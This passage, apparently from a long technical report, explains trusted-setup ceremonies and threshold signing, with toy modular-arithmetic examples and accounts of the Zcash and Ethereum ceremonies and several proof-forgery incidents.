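2. A hash function, applied to the published values, supplies a challenge that Chen can't choose, say 3.
3. Chen answers with 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, or 1 on the 11-hour clock.
4. Anyone can check that 16¹ equals 4 × 3³. That product is 108, which leaves 16.

The random 6 hides the share in the answer. A person who could answer two different challenges after the same first step could subtract one answer from the other and recover the share, so being able to answer is good evidence of knowing it. *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) found that setups need a stronger security guarantee from this proof than earlier work had established. The proof has to hold up against someone who has seen other contributors' proofs and all the intermediate strings, and might adapt them.

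The structure check makes sure that all the elements use the same secret. Chen could publish (3, 12), whose exponents are 8 and 10 when they should be 8 and 9. In a toy group anyone can work out the exponents and see the mistake, but in a real group they need a pairing. This is a function that combines an element *g*^*a* from one group with an element *h*^*b* from another, and its result depends only on the product *a* × *b*. A verifier can therefore test whether two hidden products are equal without learning the numbers. The setup also publishes *h*^τ, and the verifier checks that each element paired with *h*^τ gives the same result as the next element paired with *h*. Chen's pair fails because 8 × 8 is 64, or 9 on the clock, and the second exponent is 10.

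Doing this for thousands of neighbouring elements is slow. Buterin's post describes a shortcut in which the verifier combines all the elements using random weights and runs a single check on the result. A malformed string has a negligible chance of passing. The check protects privacy as well as money. Wang and colleagues explain that someone who publishes a deliberately malformed string can make later proofs leak a bit of the prover's private data.

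A share of zero would turn every element into *g*⁰, which is 1. In the toy setup, the pair would become (1, 1) and stay that way whatever later contributors did, so everyone would know that the secret is zero. A verifier rules this out by checking that the first element is not 1.

Setups on real curves must also check that every element lies in the correct group of prime order. In Ethereum's setup, the coordinator rejects any update that fails this check, according to an excerpt from a *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*. In the toy example, Ana could use an element outside the group to learn whether Ben's share was odd or even. The number 22 is not in the group that 2 generates, and its powers alternate between 22 and 1. If she put 22 in the string she passes to Ben, his result would be 22 if his share was odd and 1 if it was even.

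Organisers usually publish every string and proof, and anyone can repeat the checks afterwards. Kohlweiss and colleagues show that contributors who know their own step was honest need to verify the chain only from that step onward. This is attractive among rivals, because a government that made its own share properly would not have to trust the others. It would only have to check that nobody had removed its contribution.

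No check can show that a share was random or that the contributor destroyed it. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from some theoretical schemes using quantum computers, there is no general way to prove that someone has deleted digital data, because anyone can copy it first.

### What the last contributor can influence

Even with all three checks, the person who goes last can influence the result. Chen sees the pair (16, 9) before choosing, so he can try every share and keep the result he likes best. If he wants an odd first element, he can use 2, 4 or 10, which give 3, 9 and 13. The other seven shares give even numbers. With a real string, he could force the first bit to be 0 in about two tries, and each extra bit would double the number of tries.

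Chen can influence the secret this way, but he still can't calculate it, because he is multiplying by an old secret that he doesn't know. However, cryptographers had usually proved their systems secure for a τ chosen uniformly at random, and Chen's τ is not. They have dealt with this in several ways.

One remedy is to make everyone commit to a share before the setup begins. Each contributor publishes a hash of the share and some random padding, which fixes the share without revealing it. Chen then has to use 2, whatever string he receives. But the organisers need a complete list of contributors at the start, and all of them have to stay until the end. According to Electric Coin Company, contributors to Zcash's first setup had to guard their hardware throughout, and if one had dropped out, the protocol would have stopped. This kept the number of contributors to a handful. Wang and colleagues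 add that a contributor who dislikes how things are going can influence the result by threatening to stop. For five or ten governments, this veto would be a more serious problem than the fixed list, which they would negotiate anyway.

Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published a protocol in 2017 that lets contributors join and leave during the ceremony. After the last contributor finishes, the coordinator applies one more share from a random beacon, a public source of numbers that nobody can predict before a set time. Suppose the beacon gives 4. The secret becomes 8 × 4 = 32, or 10 on the clock, and the pair becomes (12, 2). Chen could not have planned for this, because he had to choose his share before the 4 existed. Whatever he did, a uniformly random beacon makes all ten possible secrets equally likely. Anyone can repeat the last step, so the coordinator can't cheat.

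Good beacons are hard to find. Organisers have typically hashed a future blockchain block, but block producers have some control over its contents. Bottinelli reports that the organisers of one Zcash setup picked a future Bitcoin block and applied the hash function 2⁴² times in a row, which makes testing candidate blocks slow.

A beacon removes the bias but adds no secrecy. Its output is public, so if Ana, Ben and Chen had all kept their shares, they could recover the trapdoor by multiplying the shares together and then multiplying by the beacon's output, 4. Wang and colleagues write that with a secure beacon the setup stays safe even if all the participants are malicious, but that can't be true of the trapdoor.

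The third approach leaves the bias alone and proves that it is harmless. *Guaranteed Output for Round-Robin Sampling Protocols* observes that some uses of jointly generated keys can tolerate a large bias. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved this for the zk-SNARK that Jens Groth published in 2016, which is widely used and has some of the shortest proofs. Roughly, they suppose that someone could take part in the setup, bias it, and then forge a proof. A researcher could then replace the honest contributor's share with a discrete logarithm problem that she can't solve, and let the forger carry on. Dishonest contributors have to prove that they know their shares, so she can extract those shares and cancel them out. What the forger does next gives her the solution to her problem. If the problem is too hard to solve, no such forger exists.

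The theorem assumes that attackers produce new group elements only by combining elements they have already seen, and that the hash function behaves like a truly random one. Cryptographers often accept both idealisations, but real attackers are not bound by them. Under these assumptions, organisers can do without a beacon. The result also covers past setups that used a doubtful beacon, since the proof can treat the beacon as one more malicious contributor. For most organisers this looks like the best trade-off of the three, although adding a beacon takes little extra effort.

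### The guarantee and its conditions

Groth's system needs two phases. The first produces a powers-of-tau string that any project can reuse. In the second, contributors add shares of a new secret to parameters made for one type of statement. An honest contributor in the first phase does not protect the second.

The one-honest-participant guarantee for such a setup has two conditions. The published parameters must pass all the checks, and in each phase at least one contributor must have drawn a share uniformly at random from the non-zero values, kept it secret, and destroyed it along with the randomness that produced it. If both hold, an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of proving a false statement, even if every other contributor colludes. Kohlweiss and colleagues show that the proofs stay private whenever the parameters pass the checks, even if no contributor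 was honest.

Destroying a share is hard because a value often stays in the computer's memory after a program finishes with it. Bottinelli warns that compilers sometimes remove the instruction to erase a value if nothing later in the program uses it. The contributor's random number generator also has to work. If it does, and the share is gone, a government that arrested the contributor a year later would find nothing to seize, and the remaining contributors couldn't reconstruct the secret without the missing share.

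At least that one honest person must have sound software. If all the contributors run the same program and it leaks their shares, a thousand contributors are no better than one. Bottinelli therefore recommends independent versions in different programming languages and on different types of computer. The mathematical design must also be right, and the parameters must contain nothing that helps a forger. Zcash's first setup failed to meet this last condition.

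The ceremony also has to admit an honest contributor. A coordinator who runs the queue never sees a share, but could turn away everyone except friends or give different people different final strings. Nikolaenko and colleagues replace the coordinator with a program on Ethereum, which accepts contributions from anyone who pays the transaction fee. The blockchain keeps the order of contributions public, but checking them there is expensive. Ng and colleagues put the cost at about $315 for a string of 1,024 elements. Their version immediately checks only the proof of knowledge and assumes that the structure is right. Anyone who finds an error can submit a short proof, and the program then goes back to the last valid string. This makes strings of about 32,000 elements practical.

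Finally, the discrete logarithm problem and its close relatives have to stay hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve them on any elliptic curve, and Buterin acknowledged in 2022 that this might make such setups useless within ten years. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected but didn't name the algorithms that were, so outsiders can't tell whether the curves behind trusted setups are among them. If someone did break one of those curves, they could calculate the trapdoor from the published string without any of the shares, even if every contributor had been honest.

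## What happened in real trusted setups

The trusted setups known to have gone wrong did so because one followed a flawed design and two projects left out a step, not because a curve was broken. Sprout, the first version of Zcash, used the flawed design, and its October 2016 ceremony is among the best documented.

### Six people and twelve computers

Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive of the company behind Zcash, picked five other people to contribute shares alongside him. He explains in Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* that he chose people whose ethics and security habits he trusted. He used false names for three of them, even with the other participants, so that an eavesdropper would not know whom to attack.

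| Participant | Background | False name | Identity public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooko Wilcox | Chief executive of the Zcash company | None | October 2016 |
| Andrew Miller | Computer scientist and technical adviser to Zcash | None | October 2016 |
| Peter Van Valkenburgh | Research director at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group | None | October 2016 |
| Derek Hinch | NCC Group, a security firm that Wilcox had hired in secret | Moses Spears | October 2016 |
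| Peter Todd | Bitcoin developer who had voiced doubts about the ceremony | Fabrice Renault | October 2016 |
| Edward Snowden | Whistleblower who exposed US surveillance programmes | John Dobbertin | April 2022 |

Snowden's participation stayed secret for more than five years, until Locke (2022), in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*, reported on a leaked video in which Snowden identified himself.

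Each participant needed two computers. One had to be new and could never be connected to a network, so its owner removed the wireless parts before switching it on for the first time. This machine created the secret share and did every calculation that involved it. The second computer exchanged messages with the other five stations over the internet and burned them onto write-once DVDs, which the participant carried to the offline machine. Results went back the same way. Sean Bowe, who wrote the software, said in a 2017 thread on the discussion site Hacker News that everyone had three turns, each taking about an hour and followed by a wait of about eight hours.

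The discs also served as evidence. If someone later discovered a bug in the DVD drives, investigators could search the discs for data that exploited it, and an attacker who had taken over the offline computer could not have erased them. NCC Group also duplicated its own station and tried to break into the copy to see how hard it would be to steal a share.

Afterwards the participants destroyed the machines. In Colorado, Josh Wilcox cut one up with an angle grinder and the remains went into a fire pit, according to Fortune (2017). Todd wrote on Hacker News that he had kept his laptop in a foil-lined box while he drove about 2,000 km across Canada. He then put on a gas mask and burned the computer with a propane torch, according to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*.

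### What the witnesses could vouch for

Wilcox invited a journalist, Morgen Peck, to watch his station in a Colorado hotel for the two days of the ceremony. She reported in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* that she could confirm the computer was new, nobody sneaked in to tamper with it while she was watching, and the memory chips were smashed and burned. She could not assess the software, and the company had not yet published it for others to check.

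On the first evening, her phone started playing audio from the participants' video call, which she had not joined, and stopped a few minutes later. A hacker who examined the phone for Wilcox found no explanation, and the phone was on its way to a security firm when she wrote her article. Eran Tromer, one of the inventors of Zcash's protocol, had once extracted a decryption key from a laptop by recording the sounds it made. He thought it extremely unlikely that an ordinary phone lying several feet away had picked up anything useful.

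Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, told Peck that only the shares should have needed to be secret. The company had hidden almost everything until after the ceremony, including the date, the participants and the source code. IANA, by contrast, publishes the script and software for its root key ceremonies. Wilcox replied that secrecy was only an extra layer. An attacker would still have had to break into six stations with different defences, one of them in a moving car.

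Todd's criticism was harder to answer because he had been one of the six participants. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that he had finished without being compromised, and noted that only one participant had to succeed. If the six were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 1 in 64 if each had a 50% chance of success, and 1 in a million if each had a 90% chance.

However, in the 2018 talk *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd argued that the six were not independent because they had all run the same software. It included a ready-made Linux system of hundreds of megabytes, too large for anyone to realistically examine. The compiler, which turned the source code into a program the computers could run, had been released only the day before. A back door in either could have exposed all six shares, and burning the laptops would not have prevented this.

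Bowe replied in the Hacker News thread that anyone could rebuild the software from its source and compare the result, so a later review would expose any tampering. NCC Group had also audited the ceremony. Todd agreed that such a review was possible but complained that a year later nobody had properly done it.

Even flawless software would have left room for doubt because, as Wilcox acknowledged, the six participants could have staged the whole ceremony, including the video, and kept their shares. Greg Slepak, a security entrepreneur, told CoinDesk that the rest of the world had to trust six people. He thought intelligence agencies were the most likely attackers, partly because each government would fear that another might compromise the ceremony first.

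### Opening the queue

For Sapling, the next version of Zcash, the company switched to the protocol that lets contributors come and go. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports 87 contributions to the first phase, between November 2017 and April 2018, and more than 90 to the second, which ended in August. Anyone could ask to take part. One contributor, Filippo Valsorda, wrote his own version of the software in a different programming language. Contributors could also check that the final record listed the hash their own computer had produced, which showed that their contribution had been included.

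According to CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018), Miller and a colleague, Ryan Pierce, took their turn in an aeroplane, using radiation from a piece of Chernobyl reactor graphite to generate random numbers. Todd welcomed the larger number of participants but considered the graphite more theatre. He had made his own share in 2016 by mashing a keyboard and felt comfortable with that.

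Ethereum's ceremony produced a powers-of-tau string for an upgrade to the blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023. People could contribute through a web page after signing in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address. An address needed at least three past transactions at first. The organisers later raised the minimum to 128 and then lowered it in steps to 8.

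These rules did not stop people from contributing repeatedly. The Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by a single person or group, and it warned projects not to treat the list as a record of unique people. The repeat contributions didn't weaken the secret, since a duplicate can't cancel an honest contribution, but nobody knows how many people took part.

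The organisers set aside two weeks for 14 "special contributions", which drew randomness from sources such as a satellite, the noise of Sydney and a dog's dinner. They hoped these would guard against the serious risk that the web page generated random numbers badly. Every contribution made through the page could then have been weak, but one from a marble machine would still have been sound. Some of these contributors used isolated machines or destroyed their hardware, and published records under names whose reputations they had reason to protect.

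The Foundation lists seven command-line programs and three browser interfaces for the ceremony. Wang and colleagues praise it for having ten different software implementations, but the software was probably slightly less varied than that, because two of the interfaces are versions of the same program. Four of the command-line programs also use the same library, blst, for elliptic-curve arithmetic, so one bug could have affected all four. Still, this was a big improvement on Sprout, where all the participants ran the same program on the same operating system.

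### What forty ceremonies left behind

From their survey, Wang and colleagues derived five properties that a good ceremony should have:

- **Available**: it runs for long enough that everyone who wants to contribute can, and nobody can shut it down by flooding it with traffic.
- **Decentralised**: it doesn't depend on a coordinator, who could come under attack or turn people away.
- **Open**: anyone interested may join.
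- **Persistent**: the records remain public after the ceremony ends.
- **Transparent**: the organisers document the procedure and the people involved, in enough detail that an outsider could write their own software.

None of the more than 40 ceremonies met all five, mainly because they relied on a coordinator. Many were also poorly documented. Some details had disappeared within a few years, and the researchers had to look for them in the Internet Archive. In their table, 15 of the 39 entries no longer have all their transcripts online. Without the intermediate strings, newcomers can't recheck each contribution, so they have to take the organisers' word that the honest contributor they are relying on was in the chain.

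The number of contributions is also often small. A dozen entries have fewer than 20, and the lowest has five. Many projects save work by borrowing their first phase from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a long-running ceremony that had received 80 contributions by the time of the survey. Sixteen entries start from its 54th contribution, so the first-phase secret behind all sixteen depends on the same 54 contributions. Perpetual Powers of Tau is also among the ceremonies with missing transcripts.

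### Failures that honesty could not prevent

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the Zcash company, was preparing a conference talk when he noticed a mistake in the academic paper behind Sprout's proofs. Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch* points out that the mistake had gone unnoticed for about four years, since Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published the paper in 2014. The paper's instructions for generating the parameters included some unnecessary elements, which the six participants published when they followed the instructions.

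To check a proof in this system, a verifier computes one part from the public statement and combines it with a part from the prover. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two parts must add up to 7, and a genuine proof has 3 and 4. A forger wants to change the public 3 to 10 and compensate with −3. Normally, the prover lacks the parameters needed for that adjustment, but the extra elements supplied them. With these elements and a single valid proof, a forger could create a proof of a different, false statement, and so mint unlimited counterfeit coins. OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a public database of software flaws, calls the extra elements "bypass elements".

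A forger didn't need the trapdoor, so forgery was possible even if all six participants had been honest and destroyed their shares.

Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency* that four people kept the vulnerability secret for almost eight months and quietly included the fix in the Sapling upgrade on 28 October 2018. They warned two other affected projects in November and told the public on 5 February 2019. Some smaller currencies with the same flaw got no warning.

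The company also removed the ceremony transcript from the internet, because it contained the elements. A forger would have needed that file, and Vac reports that hardly anyone had accessed it. This makes an attack unlikely, and the company saw no sign of one, but it admitted that it could not be certain. The removal was awkward because the ceremony's main claim to trust was its published evidence, and sceptics needed the same file to check the six participants' work.

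Sapling's developers also published extra elements, this time deliberately, to make the parameters easier to generate jointly. Electric Coin Company's *Reinforcing the Security of the Sapling MPC* reports that the company had an independent cryptographer prove that these elements did not help a forger.

Two projects failed more simply in February 2026. Both used Groth's proof system and launched without anyone contributing to the second phase of the setup. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that the setup software starts this phase with a placeholder value, which the first contributor is supposed to randomise. Because the placeholder was never replaced, anyone who noticed it could forge proofs, however honest the first-phase contributors had been.

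The first victim was Veil Cash, a service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. An attacker made 29 withdrawals without a deposit on 20–21 February and took 2.9 ether, worth about $5,700, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects. The attacker later returned the ether.

A few days later, two parties separately emptied Foom, a lottery, before a thief could. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*, an anonymous account of the incident, puts the total at $2.26 million. The security firm Decurity returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee. A researcher called duha kept about $320,000, because Foom had run a public contest in which anyone whose code could take the money was entitled to it. The incident therefore cost Foom about $420,000. zkSecurity, whose staff include duha, gave a lower total of around $1.5 million soon after the event, but its account agrees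 with Rekt's on the cause.

A scan found no other blockchain contracts with this mistake that still held significant money. zkSecurity calls Veil the first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge system in *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress*. Anyone could have spotted the problem by noticing that two published numbers that should have been different were the same. Sprout's extra elements were also public. In all three cases the evidence was available to everyone, but for a long time nobody who looked at it understood what was wrong.

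Avoiding a trusted setup does not remove the risk of counterfeiting. Orchard, a newer part of Zcash, doesn't need a trusted setup, but on 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby discovered a flaw in it that could have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. Developers fixed it by 2 June, but Wilcox, McGee and Hornby acknowledge in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that there is no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

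### Six rivals or 141,416 strangers

Even if the design is right and nobody has skipped a phase, an outsider still has to judge whether at least one contributor destroyed their share, and the evidence for that is mostly personal testimony. In *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, Grigg (2017) gives a signed account of his turn in the Sapling ceremony, starting with the cash he withdrew from two machines in the days beforehand. The signature ties the account to Grigg's key, and the hashes tie it to a particular contribution, but readers have only his word that he kept no copy of his share. Todd also published a long account of his part in the Sprout ceremony, and later redacted it.

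A large ceremony can be secure even if each contribution is unlikely to be sound. Bottinelli notes that every additional contributor raises the chance that at least one is honest. If each contribution to Ethereum's ceremony independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound, the chance that all 141,416 were bad would be less than one in 10⁶¹. Open participation also helps regardless of the number of contributors. In 2023, anyone who distrusted everyone else could have added their own share instead of relying on someone's account of burning a laptop. In Sprout's ceremony, only people Wilcox invited could do this.

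The weak point in this argument is its assumption that contributors fail independently. If there were a 1% chance that some shared cause, such as a bug in a common library, exposed every share, no number of contributors could bring the risk below 1%. With six people who each had a 50% chance of keeping their share secret, the total risk would be about 2.5%. With thirty, it would be almost exactly 1%, and the next 141,386 would reduce it by practically nothing.

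Six adversaries might do better than a crowd here, because rivals have reasons to build their own equipment, write their own software and distrust each other's. Their motives are also easier to judge than a stranger's. But Sprout didn't really test this idea. Wilcox chose every participant, including his adviser and a contractor of his, and only Todd was a declared sceptic. The participants also shared their software.

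A participant who reassures one outsider may worry another. Snowden's involvement would probably have reassured somebody who feared American intelligence, but somebody who feared Russian intelligence might have noted that he was living in Moscow. Six governments that distrust each other could still share an interest in being able to deceive a seventh.

The best evidence for the seventh government would be its own contribution. For people who can't contribute, six well-documented rivals with separate equipment seem more convincing than a crowd using one web page. Organisers could invite the rivals and also let everyone else contribute, because a bad contribution that passes the checks can't undo a good one. Ethereum came close to this with its two weeks of special contributions, although none of the fourteen came from a government.

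## Signing with a key that no single party holds

Contributors to a trusted setup can destroy their shares as soon as they have taken their turn, but the keepers of a signing key must hold theirs for as long as the key is in service because they have to sign again each quarter. A thief can keep trying to steal the shares throughout that time.

In distributed key generation, several parties run a protocol to create a key that never exists whole in one place. Threshold signing then lets a large enough group of them sign with the key without assembling it. The root KSK ceremony uses neither technique.

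### Making a key in shares

The idea began with locks. When a vault or a missile needs two people's consent, each person can secretly enter a number as the lock is set up, and the lock then opens to the sum of the two numbers. Ingemarsson and Simmons report that people had used this method for years, but it only suits cases where everyone must consent. The two added a second step in 1990, in which each participant splits their own number among others they trust to act for them. If three vice-presidents of a bank each split their number between the other two, any two can open the vault, because they have their own numbers and can together rebuild the third.

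In 1991, the Danish cryptographer Torben Pedersen turned this into a protocol for generating key pairs and added a way for participants to check the shares they receive. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen want a key that any two of them can use together. They work with the powers of 2 modulo 23 again, so exponents behave like hours on an 11-hour clock.

1. Each person picks a random line. Ana's is 3 + 5*x*, and the 3 is her contribution to the private key.
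2. Each publishes 2 raised to each of their two numbers. Ana publishes 2³ = 8 and 2⁵, which leaves 9.
3. Each privately sends the others the height of the line at their positions, which are 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for Chen. Ana sends Ben 3 + 5 × 2 = 13, or 2 on the clock.
4. Each checks what arrives. Ben calculates 2² = 4 and compares it with 8 × 9², which also leaves 4. If the two had differed, he would have complained publicly.
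5. Each adds up the heights at their own position. The total is their share of the key.

| Line | Height for Ana | Height for Ben | Height for Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 3 + 5*x* | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Ben's, 4 + 2*x* | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Chen's, 10 + 8*x* | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of the key | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The three lines add up to 6 + 4*x*, which nobody has computed, and the private key is 6. Everyone can work out the public key by multiplying the first numbers that the participants published. The product, 8 × 16 × 12, leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, as does 2⁶. If signing requires *t* people, each participant replaces the line with a curve that takes *t* points to determine.

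Ana's contribution keeps the key secret even if Ben's and Chen's random number generators are rigged, as long as her messages to them stay private. IANA's single HSM does not provide this protection.

### Leaving at the right moment

Pedersen's protocol has a weakness that went unnoticed for years. A participant who sends a bad share can be disqualified, and the others then drop that person's line from the total. Chen can exploit this rule by deliberately sending Ana a wrong height and waiting for her to complain. By then everyone has published, so he knows that the public key will be 18 if he stays in and 8 × 16, which leaves 13, if he is disqualified. He can get an odd key by ignoring the complaint so that the group disqualifies him, or an even one by publishing the correct height and staying in.

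With a real key, this choice raises the chance that the last bit is the one he wants from one half to three quarters. Several colluders who can each stay or drop out could bias more bits. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007) describes the attack and a repair.

The repair makes everyone commit to their numbers before anyone can see the resulting public key. Each participant first publishes their numbers mixed with extra random ones, which fixes the numbers without revealing anything about them. The group then distributes shares, handles complaints and decides who is included before anyone publishes the values that determine the public key. If Chen then refuses to publish his, the others pool the shares he has already given them, rebuild his contribution and include it anyway.

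The repair requires extra communication, and a group may not need it. Gennaro and colleagues prove that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for Schnorr signatures, despite the bias. Kohlweiss and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the last contributor to a trusted setup. In both cases, a cheating participant can influence the key but can't learn it.

Katz observes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most proposed protocols either let a single corrupt party bias the key or let one prevent the group from producing a key. Both problems can be avoided if a majority of participants are honest. Under that condition, the protocol in *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* guarantees a key in three rounds of messages, even against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running.

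### Schnorr signatures

A Schnorr signature is the same proof that contributors to a trusted setup use to show they know their share, except that the message is included in the hash that produces the challenge. The signer's response is a random number plus the challenge times the private key. This formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, so several people can each calculate part of the response.

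Suppose Ana and Chen want to sign a message while Ben is away. Their positions, 1 and 3, determine two public weights, 7 and 5, which turn their shares into the key: 7 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 105, or 6 on the clock. Neither does this sum. Instead:

1. Ana picks 2 at random and publishes 2² = 4. Chen picks 7 and publishes 2⁷, which leaves 13. The product of the published numbers leaves 6.
2. The hash of that 6, the public key and the message gives a challenge, say 3.
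3. Ana answers with 2 + 3 × 7 × 10 = 212, or 3 on the clock. Chen answers with 7 + 3 × 5 × 7 = 112, or 2.
4. The signature is the pair (6, 5), where 5 is the sum of the answers.

Anyone can check that 2⁵ and 6 × 18³ both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. This is the ordinary test for a Schnorr signature under the public key 18, so the verifier needs no special software. Because the test is the same either way, the verifier can't tell whether two people signed or one person with a copy of the whole key, so evidence that the key is split has to come from the ceremony that made it.

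The toy version is unsafe when a group signs many messages at once. A dishonest signer could open many sessions, wait for the others to publish the public counterparts of their random numbers, and choose his own so that the answers combine into a signature on a message nobody approved. FROST, the best-known threshold version of Schnorr, prevents this. Each signer publishes two values instead of one, and a hash of the message and everyone's published values determines how to combine them, which ties each answer to one session. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it for the internet research community. Signers exchange messages twice, and they can do the first exchange before they know what they will sign.

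The specification does not cover distributed key generation, but an appendix describes a method in which a trusted dealer hands out the shares. If a group of rivals used that method, no signer would hold the whole key, but the dealer might still have it.

Random numbers matter more during signing than during key generation. If somebody can predict that Ana will pick 2, her answer of 3 gives away her share. Subtracting the 2 leaves 1, which must equal 3 × 7 × her share on the clock, so her share must be 10. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each signer hash fresh randomness together with the secret share, so that a predictable generator alone doesn't expose the share. A machine built to cheat could skip that step. One good generator can protect a jointly made key on the day of the ceremony, but afterwards the key stays secret only if fewer than *t* of the signing machines leak their shares.

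### ECDSA and RSA

ECDSA, the signature type that IANA plans to adopt for the root, is harder to split. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, give the formula for the secret part of a signature as

*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*e* + *r* × *d*),

where *d* is the private key, *k* is a fresh random secret, *e* comes from the message and *r* is public. The trouble is that the signers have to multiply two secrets, the inverse of *k* and the key *d*, when each of them holds only a piece of both. If Ana and Ben hold one secret as 2 + 5 and the other as 3 + 4, the product includes 2 × 4 and 5 × 3, and each of these needs one number from each person.

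The simplest way around this is for each signer to multiply their own two shares. But the product of two lines is a curve that takes three points to determine, so a key that two people could reconstruct would need three to sign. In general, *t* shareholders could reconstruct the key, but 2*t* − 1 would be needed to sign with it. With nine shareholders and *t* = 5, all nine would have to take part. Newer protocols use encryption to calculate the products of different signers' shares, so that *t* signers are enough.

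*Threshold DSS Signatures without a Trusted Party*, Langford's early paper on ECDSA's predecessor, gives a full solution only for groups in which any two members can sign together. It also sketches two ways to extend that solution.

An RSA signature is the message raised to the private exponent, so if three people hold exponents that add up to the private one, each can raise the message to their own exponent, and they can multiply the results to get the signature. Making the key together is harder, because the public key contains the product of two large primes that nobody is allowed to know.

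The participants can build each candidate prime as a sum of private numbers and use a secure protocol to reveal only the product of two candidates. They then have to test whether both factors are prime without seeing either. For a 3,072-bit RSA key, about one in 530 random odd candidates of the right length is prime. A single machine can test candidates separately and keep the primes, but a group that can test only the product needs both candidates to be prime at once, which happens about once in 280,000 tries. Real protocols discard most bad candidates earlier, but making RSA keys jointly remains slow.

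Earlier threshold RSA schemes required a special, rarer kind of prime, which made it harder to generate the key jointly. *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* (Damgård, 2000) removed both that requirement and the need for a dealer, with a scheme as fast as the fastest earlier one.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could break all three of these signature types. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035 unless they are combined with a post-quantum scheme. Governments setting up a long-lived key together now would therefore want a threshold version of a post-quantum standard, most likely ML-DSA.

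ML-DSA resembles Schnorr, but its secrets are lists of small numbers, so a signer's answers can leak information about them. Suppose the challenge times the secret is always between −3 and 3, and the signer hides this product by adding a random number between −10 and 10. An answer of 12 would reveal that the product is at least 2. The signer therefore discards any answer outside the range −7 to 7 and starts again. Every answer within that range is equally likely whatever the product is, so it reveals nothing about the secret. In the real scheme, a signer needs about four or five attempts on average.

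A single signer can discard a bad signing attempt in private, but the members of a group have to detect one without showing each other the parts that would leak information about the key. If every signer had to pass a separate test in the same attempt, with a one in five chance each, three signers would succeed once in 125 attempts and six once in about 15,600. The weights used to combine Shamir shares can also be huge and turn small secrets into large ones.

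*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by splitting the secret into pieces that stay small and by tuning the test. It presents the first threshold scheme fully compatible with the standard. The scheme works for up to six parties, each of whom sends at most about 1 megabyte on average, and the researchers tested it over local and long-distance networks. Six parties is enough for many companies but leaves little room in an agreement among governments.

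Hash-based signatures, the other post-quantum family that NIST has standardised, look worse for this purpose. Brandão and Peralta don't expect an efficient threshold version for groups in general, because the signers would have to compute a great many hashes jointly.

NIST's call invites teams to submit threshold schemes for study. NIST has since heard three rounds of plans, with 26 in the first, 10 in the second and 24 in the third, which ended on 13 October 2026. Mithril, Quorus and TALUS offer threshold ML-DSA, and the Mithril and TALUS teams say that patents may apply. TORTL offers distributed key generation for elliptic-curve and ML-DSA-type keys.

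The original deadline for complete submissions, with code and security proofs, was 19 October 2026, but NIST left the deadlines to be confirmed after the third round. It expects to publish a first report in about 2027, which will describe and compare the schemes and may recommend a further process, so official approval of any particular design is some way off.

### Forging and blocking

The choice of *t* is a political decision, whatever the signature type. Suppose *n* parties hold shares and any *t* of them can sign.

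- Any *t* colluders can forge a signature. They can also pool their shares and reconstruct the private key, after which each of them can sign alone, for ever, without the others knowing.
- Any *n* − *t* + 1 parties can block a signature by staying away, because they leave only *t* − 1 behind.

With *n* keyholders, the number of people needed to forge a signature and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the first by one lowers the second by one. For the DNS root's officers, the numbers are three and five, respectively.

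A party that sends invalid data can usually do no more harm than one that stays away. In FROST, the others can check each signer's response against public values, identify the one that misbehaved and try again without it. Many proposed schemes accept that a dishonest signer can interrupt signing. Brandão and Peralta allow submissions that protect the key but let a dishonest signer abort a session, as long as availability isn't critical to the use. Availability probably is critical for a key that governments need on a certain date.

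A trusted setup is secure if at least one participant is honest. The same guarantee for threshold signing would mean that *n* − 1 colluders can't forge a signature. Only *t* = *n* achieves that, and it lets any participant permanently block signing, even by accidentally losing their share.

Rival governments don't collude at random. Their seats are more likely to vote in blocs. Take two blocs with *a* seats each and nobody else:

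- If *t* is *a* or less, either bloc can sign alone.
- If *t* is more than *a*, either bloc can block, because the other has only *a* seats.

No threshold avoids both. Giving each bloc 50 seats instead of one doesn't help, and neither does better cryptography, because the argument depends only on seat counts.

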